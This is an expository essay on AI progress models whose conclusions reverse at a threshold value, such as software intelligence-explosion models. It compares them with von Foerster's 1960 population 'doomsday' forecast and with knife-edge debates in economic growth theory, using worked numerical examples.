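# Acting on AI forecasts whose conclusions flip at a knife-edge parameter value

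## Models whose conclusion reverses at a threshold

Some mathematical models of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have a knife-edge threshold, a parameter value at which the model's long-run conclusion reverses. The model predicts that progress will speed up without end if the parameter is slightly above the threshold and keep slowing if it is slightly below. These models describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers use them mainly to study whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing power and the number of human researchers fixed.

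Such a model is hard to act on because the best estimates of the parameter lie on both sides of the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran a model of this kind many times, drawing its inputs from their plausible ranges, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. An adviser using that result would have to tell a minister that the two opposite forecasts are about equally likely.

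People give advice even when a forecast's conclusion reverses at an uncertain threshold. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, urges policymakers, including heads of government, to prepare now, and its suggestions include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence on the key parameter as inconclusive but still recommends being "prepared for this eventuality". Whether inconclusive evidence justifies preparing depends on what exactly reverses at the threshold and how soon anyone would notice.

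### The idea equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research turns into new ideas. In the notation of the philosopher Toby Ord (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In the AI versions, it usually means how efficiently software turns computing power into useful work. The left-hand side is the rate at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

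The exponents are easiest to read as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that in a power function the elasticity is the exponent. So if λ is 0.6, one per cent more research labour raises the rate of improvement by about 0.6%, and doubling the labour multiplies the rate by about 1.5, not 2. Some of the added labour is lost because teams duplicate experiments and large groups spend time coordinating, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

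The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a research staff of constant size would improve A by the same percentage every year. With β at 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the percentage growth the same staff can achieve. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

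With human researchers alone, and a fixed number of them, any β above zero makes growth slow down. Things change if AI does the research. The supply of research labour is then the computing power devoted to it, C, multiplied by the efficiency A with which software uses that power. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate with strength λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate with strength β. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Researchers express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. This ratio is the number of doublings of software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research input. One doubling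 of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows by a larger factor than the research needed for the next doubling, so that doubling takes less time.

The equation has three regimes. When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Calling this a "slowdown" is slightly misleading, since A still increases without limit, though more slowly than any exponential curve. When r equals 1, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially at a constant rate. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, even without growth in outside inputs. In this equation, that self-sustaining acceleration is hyperbolic, meaning the curve rises towards a vertical line.

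The vertical line marks a definite date at which A is infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord retells a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

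Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to arrive. The usual reading is that the date marks a point by which the model must have failed, because progress has met a physical limit or because some step in the research cannot get any shorter. A hyperbola might still describe the period before that better than an exponential does, and across an enormous range of capability. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. It also has its threshold at 1, so it agrees with λ/β about the direction of change, though not about the size.)

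### Two senses of "knife-edge"

Economists have long used "knife-edge" for a result that needs one exact value of a parameter. Steady exponential growth is such a result here because it requires r to be exactly 1, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call that regime knife-edge. If r could be any number within some range, the chance that it is exactly 1 is zero. Forecasters who assume steady growth without explaining why λ and β should match are open to this objection.

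Tadepalli writes that progress in efficiency is "on the knife-edge", meaning that his estimate is so near the threshold that the conclusion could go either way. This is as much a problem for people who predict an explosion as for people who predict a slowdown. A table in Ord's paper shows how abrupt the flip is in theory. When the exponent 1 + λ − β is 0.999, A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time, which is fast but never infinite. When the exponent is 1.001, A reaches infinity in a finite time. No measurement of AI progress is nearly that precise, and Ord concludes that if the measured values are close to the threshold, the future behaviour will be extremely hard to determine.

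The model can still be useful for decisions when r might be close to 1, as a worked example shows.

### Ten doublings on either side of the threshold

Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In this example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The unit of time is the length of the first doubling, which is the same in all three cases.

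| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.7 (r ≈ 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Doublings completed by time 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Time taken by ten doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Doublings completed by time 14 | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| Time at which A becomes infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

The long-run conclusions in the outer columns are opposite, but the time needed for ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, differs between them by less than a factor of two. If the first doubling takes six months, the thousandfold gain takes 3.7 years on the accelerating path, five years on the steady one and seven on the slowing one. An adviser who assumed that the first doubling takes a year, when it actually takes six months, would make about as large an error as one who had the sign of the feedback wrong.

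The paths later diverge sharply. By time 14, which is year seven if the first doubling takes six months, technology has improved about a thousandfold on the slowing path, about 16,000-fold on the steady path, and about a trillionfold on the accelerating path, which reaches infinity less than one time unit later. An adviser therefore needs to know which stretch of the curve the decision depends on. The three models roughly agree over the stretch that matters for deciding whether an inspection regime must be ready before a thousandfold improvement. They disagree completely about where the process ends, but few people trust the equation that far anyway.

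The forecasts agree more closely when β is nearer the threshold. At β = 0.59 and β = 0.61, which are still on opposite sides, ten doublings take 9.7 and 10.3 units. With β = 0.59 the model reaches infinity, but only after about 145 units, or 72 years if the first doubling takes six months. This also partly weakens the objection to exact values. Exponential growth lasts for ever only if r is exactly 1, but it is a good approximation over ten doublings for any r reasonably close to 1.

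The side of the threshold on which a parameter falls matters much more when the gap is larger. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap between λ and β of 0.39 in its illustrations. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the last, and a thousandfold gain takes 3.9 units of time. With a gap of the same size on the other side of the threshold, the same gain takes about 45 units. The two times differ by a factor of more than eleven, compared with less than two for the small gap. A parameter that certainly lies very near its threshold is therefore less of a problem for planning than one that may lie well away from it on either side. An adviser cannot tell which situation holds from the ratio r alone, because r determines whether doublings lengthen or shorten, but the pace at which they do so depends on the difference λ − β.

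All of this assumes that λ and β stay constant while technology improves a thousandfold or a trillionfold. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this assumption. They say an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then fade as some input runs short, and that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. If r stayed above 1 for twenty doublings of software efficiency and then fell below 1, this would count as a failed explosion by the long-run test, even though efficiency would have improved about a millionfold.

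### Risk, uncertain parameters and uncertain models

In this debate, "uncertain" covers several conditions that call for different treatment. The mildest is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Li and colleagues add pure risk to the standard model by letting improvements arrive at random times while assuming that r is known. If each improvement doubles A and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the singularity comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range from about 10 to 32 months. In their model, the randomness affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does. An explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible when r is 1 or less.

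Even if the equation is right, r may be uncertain, and then the model can give only a probability that an explosion will happen. The average waiting time can be infinite even among the cases in which an explosion is certain. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/(λ − β), so values barely above the threshold imply immensely long waits, and if such values have any appreciable probability, they make the average infinite. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches one published 90% interval, from 0.727 to 2.094. Among the cases where r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, 15% of the waits exceed five years, and the mean is infinite. An adviser who is asked when to expect an explosion would badly mislead the person asking by giving the average, but could still give the median or the chance of an explosion within a given number of years.

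Even a perfect measurement of r might not settle the question, because the model itself is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers research that needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. If labour is a poor substitute for that computing power, extra AI researchers soon stop helping. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find, and an r of 1.2 falls far short of that. Tadepalli's own model has two conditions instead of one. AI systems must become cheaper to run as researchers and also able to do a growing share of research tasks, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, however short, A never becomes infinite in finite time, whatever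 the value of r. With r above 1, A still grows faster than any exponential, so most of what worries policymakers remains even without a singularity.

Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024) draw similar distinctions for the economics of climate change in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*. They separate risk within a model from ambiguity about how much weight to give different models or parameter values, and both of these from misspecification, the possibility that every model under consideration has flaws nobody has identified. They use ambiguity and misspecification to approach deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. An unknown r does not by itself create deep uncertainty, because the adviser would face only ordinary risk if everyone accepted the same equation and the same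 probability distribution for r.

No such agreement exists about AI. Tadepalli's 49% is the frequency of explosions in one model under one set of distributions, and he says the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Anyone who tells a minister the odds are "about fifty-fifty" should also state those conditions. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the course of AI as "highly uncertain" and gives policymakers a set of scenarios to plan with. There are also formal decision rules for this situation, such as minimax regret. It takes a list of possible futures, without probabilities, and picks the policy whose worst shortfall against the best available choice is smallest.

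## The forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast a finite-time singularity in *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed, and the population is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

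The forecast's key parameter was far from its threshold, and its reported measurement error was small. The conclusion still reversed, because the measured relationship stopped holding.

### The formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

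dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1+1/k)

The data determine the constants a₀ and k. Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), so 1/k does the same job here as λ − β does in the idea equation, and its threshold is zero. Any positive value, however small, makes the yearly increase slightly more than proportional to N and so leads to a date of infinity. The solution is:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

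Here t₀ is the date of infinity, which the authors called "doomsday", and K is another constant.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, from sources including United Nations and League of Nations publications, encyclopaedias and almanacs. The best fit put t₀ at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years and k at 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. With k so close to 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model. (The paper gives 0.445 as the fraction of the remaining time that the next doubling takes, but its own formula yields 0.50.) *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) also describes growth that depends on the square of the population.

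The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fine print of his paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years.

### How far the date could move

The authors tested how the date depended on the sample by imagining earlier forecasters. They wrote that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. These margins measure only how tightly the data fix the date if the equation continues to hold, so their narrowing doesn't show that the forecast became more reliable.

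The date also depends heavily on the exponent. In the formula, population grows by about 1.5% a year in 1960, and the time left until it becomes infinite is k divided by the growth rate. Holding that 1.5% fixed and lowering 1/k from 1.01 to 0.5 moves the date from 2026 to about 2093. Lowering 1/k to 0.1 moves it to the 2620s, and at zero the population never becomes infinite.

In practice, k and t₀ can also trade off against each other. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer, notes that a k of 1.17 with a date near 2100 also gives "a reasonably nice fit". That version implies growth of only about 0.8% a year in 1960, which was much too low even then. Still, it suggests that the long record by itself fixed the date less firmly than "plus or minus 5.5 years" implies.

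### The demographers' replies and the authors' remedy

Demographers forecast population by considering births, deaths and migration separately, and many disliked a formula that included none of them. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces an account from *Science* of their objections. One was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is correct, but the formula requires doublings that fast only from the middle of 2025, when it already predicts about 120 billion people. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population but not the forecast of more than 25 billion people by 2020.

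In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn went further and predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It did prove unreliable, but later than he expected, since the formula stayed close to the actual population for another three decades.

Von Foerster and his co-authors answered their critics in *Science* twice in 1961 and once in 1962, when they discussed "projections" versus "forecasts". A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast asserts that the outcome will happen. The 1960 paper was conditional in this sense, because its subtitle includes "if it grows as it has grown". *Time* listed further conditions in its 1960 report, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply.

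The paper also proposed that society build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant. Its authors thought the level mattered less than finding a way to maintain it. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, births would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They relayed suggestions that included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

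People still disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom Slashdot quotes, treats its failure as a warning against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that the date was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster, and says von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did. The proposal for a peoplo-stat supports that reading. Rocha also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict systems that regulate themselves. That is harder to accept, because von Foerster's paper relies on past data when it concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations.

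### The formula against the counts

The table compares the formula's mid-year values with population figures from various dates. The figures for 1650, 1850, 1950 and 1997 come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), and the 1960 figure comes from Gibbs. The 1976 figure comes from Keyfitz's *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977). The 1990 figure is the UN's, as given in Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), and the 1994 figure comes from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994).

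| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For thirty years after publication, the formula slightly underestimated world population. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. These accounts hardly conflict, because the formula and the count were then within about 2% of each other. After that the formula failed completely. Even with t₀ moved to 2032, the late end of the published margin, it gives about 31 billion people for 2026.

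The growth rate was an earlier warning sign. It peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963–64, three years after the paper appeared, according to US Census Bureau figures. In the table below, the 1976 rate is derived from Keyfitz's remark that growth at the then-current pace would bring 15 billion people by 2050, and the 1994 rate from Moffett's remark that population would double by 2035. The last column keeps k at 0.99 and uses the actual growth rate to recalculate when population would become infinite.

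| Year | Growth in the formula | Actual growth | Date of infinity implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2008 |
| 1976 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2031 |
| 1994 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2052 |
| 2004 | 4.4% | 1.3% | 2080 |

The formula agreed with population counts until the early 1990s, although the growth rate had by then been falling for a generation. Population is an accumulated total, so it responds late to a change in the growth rate. Even the growth rate did not immediately show that the forecast was wrong. In 1976 it still implied a date within the paper's margin of error, and the only sign of a problem was that the rate had fallen when the formula required it to rise. By 1994 the implied date was moving later by more than a year each year.

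For many decisions in 1960, the choice of equation hardly mattered. Steady growth of 2% a year from 3 billion people gives 5.4 billion in 1990, about as close to the true figure as the doomsday formula's result. A government planning farms and schools for the next thirty years could have used either equation. For 2026, steady growth gives 11 billion, which is a third too high, while the doomsday formula gives more than fifty times the true figure.

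A government could justify slowing population growth without a forecast of infinite population, but it had to choose how much compulsion to use. Alarm about population, to which this paper contributed a little, was part of the background to India's sterilisation drive of 1975–77 and China's one-child policy. Birth rates also fell in many countries that used no compulsion. Harsh measures therefore harmed people to slow growth that might have slowed without them.

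### Why the past looked hyperbolic and the future did not

In a 1993 paper on population growth and technological change since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever technology raises incomes above subsistence, people have more surviving children until incomes fall back, so population tracks the level of technology. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful to everyone, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. In the simplest version, the population's growth rate is therefore exactly proportional to its size. This corresponds to k = 1, close to the 0.99 that von Foerster and his colleagues had measured.

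Kremer also had evidence beyond the world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had better technology and denser settlement when Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The ranking matched this prediction, with the Old World first, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Five or so regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but this comparison could not have tested a curve fitted to world totals.

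The mechanism could break at the link between living standards and population growth. Von Foerster's paper treated a population's growth rate as, in a sense, a reflection of its standard of living, so that better conditions meant faster growth. In the demographic transition, that link reverses. Death rates fall first, through better medicine, sanitation and food supply, and population growth speeds up because birth rates are still high. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows even though people are richer. The very fast growth of the 1960s, during the first phase, kept population ahead of the formula, but the later slowdown proved the formula wrong.

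Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Researchers still argue about why people did. Proposed causes include women's education, city life, lower infant mortality and family planning programmes, and some give part of the credit to alarm about population growth. If that is right, warnings like von Foerster's helped make their own predictions false, although a single paper can hardly have accounted for much of the change.

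Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population stable in the long run. The UN projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Discover reported on a study with a similar result in 1997, in which population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years and would probably never double again. Extrapolating the fall in births without limit would repeat the 1960 mistake in the other direction. The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* notes that standard projections show no dramatic shrinking.

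The end of hyperbolic population growth left open whether economic output could grow hyperbolically. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the loop broke at the step where wealth turned into more people, and suggests that AI might repair it by turning money directly into researchers. In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model includes random shocks to growth, so it produces a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047.

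Roodman's range reflects more uncertainty than a single date does, but it covers only some of the ways the forecast could be wrong. The shocks in his model can delay or hasten the explosion, much as random arrival times do in Li and colleagues' model of AI progress. They do not represent a lasting change in how growth works, such as the one that began in the 1960s when richer people started having fewer children. World output has also grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s, although an equation of this kind implies that growth should speed up as the economy gets larger.

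## Growth theory and the exponent of exactly one

Economists have argued about knife-edge thresholds since the 1930s, mostly while trying to explain why growth is steady. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the usual growth models reproduce this only if some relationship in them is exactly proportional, meaning it has an exponent of exactly one. The argument affected policy advice because these exponents also determine whether a policy can raise the growth rate permanently or only raise income once.

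### Harrod's unstable path and Solow's reply

In *An Essay in Dynamic Theory* (1939), the economist Roy Harrod used the term "warranted rate" for the growth rate at which firms sell just what they expected to sell. HET Website's *Harrod's Model I* gives the rate as s/v, where s is the share of income that people save and v is the capital that firms need for each extra unit of yearly output. If people save 12% of income and each extra pound of yearly output needs four pounds of capital, the warranted rate is 3%.

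Small departures from this path grow. If demand grows slightly faster than 3%, firms' stocks run down and they order more equipment, which raises demand further. If it grows slightly slower, unsold goods pile up and firms cut their orders, which slows demand further. The warranted rate also matches the "natural" rate, the growth of the labour force and its productivity, only by coincidence. With a natural rate of 2%, the economy in the example would eventually run out of workers.

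In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow traced the second difficulty to Harrod's assumption that capital and labour work in fixed proportions. If firms can substitute one for the other, v adjusts. In the example, capital builds up until each pound of output uses six pounds of capital, and 12% divided by six gives the natural rate of 2%. Solow called the property he had removed a "knife-edge". Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) describe the common history, in which Solow corrected Harrod's unstable model. That history leaves out Solow's assumption that firms invest all saving, which prevents Harrod's problem with demand from arising in his model.

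The two models lead to different advice about saving. In Harrod's formula, raising the saving rate from 12% to 16% lifts warranted growth from 3% to 4%. Development planners used similar arithmetic for decades to work out how much investment or aid a country needed. In Solow's model, the same increase leaves long-run growth at 2%. If the elasticity of output with respect to capital is one third, income ends up about 15% higher than it would have been without the extra saving. Long-run growth per person in this model comes from technology, which Solow did not explain.

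### Whether a research subsidy raises growth for ever

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is in effect a special case of the idea equation, in which λ is 1 and β is zero. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of researchers, so a subsidy that permanently increases their number by 10% permanently raises growth from 2% to 2.2%.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had already risen greatly. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and about a million by the late 1980s. Romer's equation implies that this increase should have raised the growth rate fivefold, but productivity growth did not rise at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite later research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors showing the same pattern in individual industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress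 has required ever more research effort.

Jones made β positive. Technology growth then settles at λn/β, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. A subsidy speeds up growth for a while, but ideas get harder to find and growth returns to its old rate. The subsidy does permanently raise the level of technology, eventually by a factor of 2^r if the number of researchers doubles.

The evidence also gives a rough value for r, because in steady growth r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. The workforce's fivefold rise in less than forty years is about 4% a year. If technology improved by between 1% and 2% a year, r was between a quarter and a half. At r = 1/3, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology 26% better.

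Economists call Jones's version semi-endogenous growth because it explains technology but relies on a factor outside the model to keep growth going. In practice that factor is population, according to Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003). An adviser who accepts this model would expect growth to fade as world population levels off, whatever governments spend on research.

The evidence does not fully settle the matter. In "second-wave" models, a larger population also develops more kinds of product, so research is spread more thinly and growth does not accelerate. Growth depends on research effort per product, and a research subsidy can again raise growth permanently. These models need the number of products to grow exactly in proportion to population, which looks at least as delicate as Romer's assumption. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,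 treats this approach and Jones's as the two main ones in current theory. It adds that effective altruists forecasting the effects of AI have almost always used Jones's.

### Every steady path needs an exact assumption

Jones's objection to Romer became known as the linearity critique because steady growth in any quantity X requires X's yearly increase to be proportional to X raised to the power of exactly one. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, points out that no data could rule out a small enough deviation from an exponent of one. Economists have variously applied this exponent of one to physical capital, human skills, technology and population.

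Jones preferred to place the exponent of exactly one in population growth, because he regarded it as a biological fact that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow doubted this, replying that fertility "is surely a social phenomenon in rich societies". The fall in birth rates since the 1960s supports Solow. It also means that Jones's model moved the assumption into a relationship that was already changing.

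Growiec proved that any model required to produce a growth pattern of a form fixed in advance needs at least one knife-edge condition, even if the growth is slower than exponential. Relaxing one condition moves the requirement "one level deeper". He also proved that adding an arbitrarily small term of the right kind can make any model of unlimited growth either reach infinity in finite time or level off.

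The second theorem is less alarming for forecasters than it sounds. Suppose X starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year. Adding 0.0001 times the square of X to its yearly increase makes X reach infinity after about 265 years, while subtracting the same term makes X level off at 200. After thirty years, however, both paths are within half a per cent of ordinary 2% growth. If every model contains an exact assumption, finding one is a poor reason to reject a model.

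### How quickly growth returns to its steady rate

In Jones's model, a research subsidy raises the growth rate of technology, g, only temporarily. The proportional rate of change of g is λn − βg, which is zero on the steady path. Near that path, any gap between g and its steady value shrinks at the rate βg, so it halves every ln 2/(βg) years. With g at 2%, the half-life is about 350 years if β is 0.1 and about 12 years if β is 3.

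The table shows what happens if a government permanently doubles the number of researchers. It assumes that λ is 1 and that growth would otherwise have stayed at 2%, and compares technology with the level it would have reached without the policy.

| | β = 0 (Romer) | β = 0.1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology after 10 years | 1.22 times | 1.22 times | 1.13 times |
| Technology after 30 years | 1.82 times | 1.76 times | 1.22 times |
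| Growth rate after 30 years | 4.0% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Technology after 100 years | 7.4 times | 5.3 times | 1.26 times |
| Eventual gain | unlimited | about 1,000 times | 1.26 times |

An adviser who believed Romer's model and one who believed β was 0.1 would disagree about whether the subsidy raises growth permanently. They would still recommend much the same budget, because no government plans far enough ahead for the difference to matter. But the choice of model matters in practice if β is 3, which is close to what the history of research suggests. A finance ministry that used Romer's equation would then overestimate the thirty-year gain nearly fourfold, though the subsidy may still be worth its cost.

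The same holds on the explosive side. With a fixed research workforce and β at −0.1, growth that starts at 2% a year reaches infinity after 500 years, but after thirty years it is still only 2.1%. These delays are long because whole economies grow slowly and the time scale is proportional to 1/(βg). Software efficiency that doubles every six months grows about seventy times as fast, so the accelerating path in the earlier ten-doublings example reached infinity in only about seven years. Growth economists could often ignore which side of the threshold an economy was on, but in AI software forecasts the difference matters much sooner.

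### Automating the whole economy

Growth models have long tried to match two regularities, steady growth and a stable labour share of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews ways AI might break one or both. Explosive growth, in which the economy's growth rate keeps rising, is the possibility that gets the most attention.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) studied this by treating AI as a continuation of automation, with machines taking over one task after another. They found that growth can explode if machines take over the production of both goods and ideas, but that tasks that still require people may limit it.

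A simplified model shows why automating the production of goods matters as well as automating research. Suppose research uses a fixed share of the economy's output, and capital earns a share α of income. One per cent better technology eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) per cent, because part of the extra output pays for machines that produce still more. The larger output also pays for more research. Growth is explosive if λ/(1 − α) exceeds β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1 − α. When capital earns a third of income, r must exceed 2/3. With r at its historical value of about 1/3, capital would have to earn more than two thirds of income. As automation approaches completion, α approaches 1 and almost any positive r is enough.

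*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many sectors whose technologies improve one another. Whether growth explodes depends on a matrix with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry can be read as the percentage by which one sector's technology eventually improves when another's improves by one per cent. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which a suitably balanced improvement across all sectors is multiplied when it feeds through the sectors once. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue is above 1. With only one sector, and AI doing its research, the eigenvalue is r.

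Linked sectors can cross the threshold together even if neither would do so alone. Suppose a one per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% in software and 0.5% in computer chips, while a one per cent improvement in chips leads to 0.3% in chips and 0.4% in software. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.06, so growth accelerates. If the effect of software on chips falls to 0.4% and that of chips on software to 0.3%, the eigenvalue drops to 0.98 and growth slows. An adviser who looked only at the software figure of 0.8 would wrongly rule out an explosion in the first case.

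Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. They ran a simple simulation with inputs chosen to match trends in AI progress. In the simulation, a singularity arrives within six years when AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

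### Weak links

The history of technology gives little support for such a sudden change. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses Jones's observation that US growth stayed at about 2% through 150 years of major inventions, including vastly cheaper computers. All those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth from falling.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the idea of weak links to explain why in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their central parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output, however abundant the others become. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of only (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

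Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 2% if σ is 0.5. They also represent the automation of all cognitive work as infinite productivity in a third of the economy. Output then rises by about 19% if σ is 0.3, rises by 50% if it is 0.5, and more than triples if it is 0.75. The gain becomes infinite at σ = 1, so this parameter has a threshold too.

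Those calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread through goods production and research, using two calibrations. One assumes that machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, by 3.6 percentage points a year. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve at the computer industry's rate of 9.5 points a year.

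In the private-business version, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the long run, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and falls to about 0.5% if 3% of tasks always need people. But the paper describes these paths as "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

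Between those extremes is a case in which the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if a measure of total feedback, Φ, is above 1. It equals r, which they set at 1/3, multiplied by the strength with which new ideas raise output. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry version and 0.95 in the private-business version. The second figure is remarkably close to the threshold. It rests on a long-run capital share of about 36%, and a share of 38% would be enough to push Φ above 1. In their data, capital's share was 42% in 2023. (The draft lists 3.46 for the parameter that determines the long-run share, which would make the share 41% and Φ 1.13. The published results fit 3.93, the value listed for a neighbouring parameter, so the authors have probably swapped the two.)

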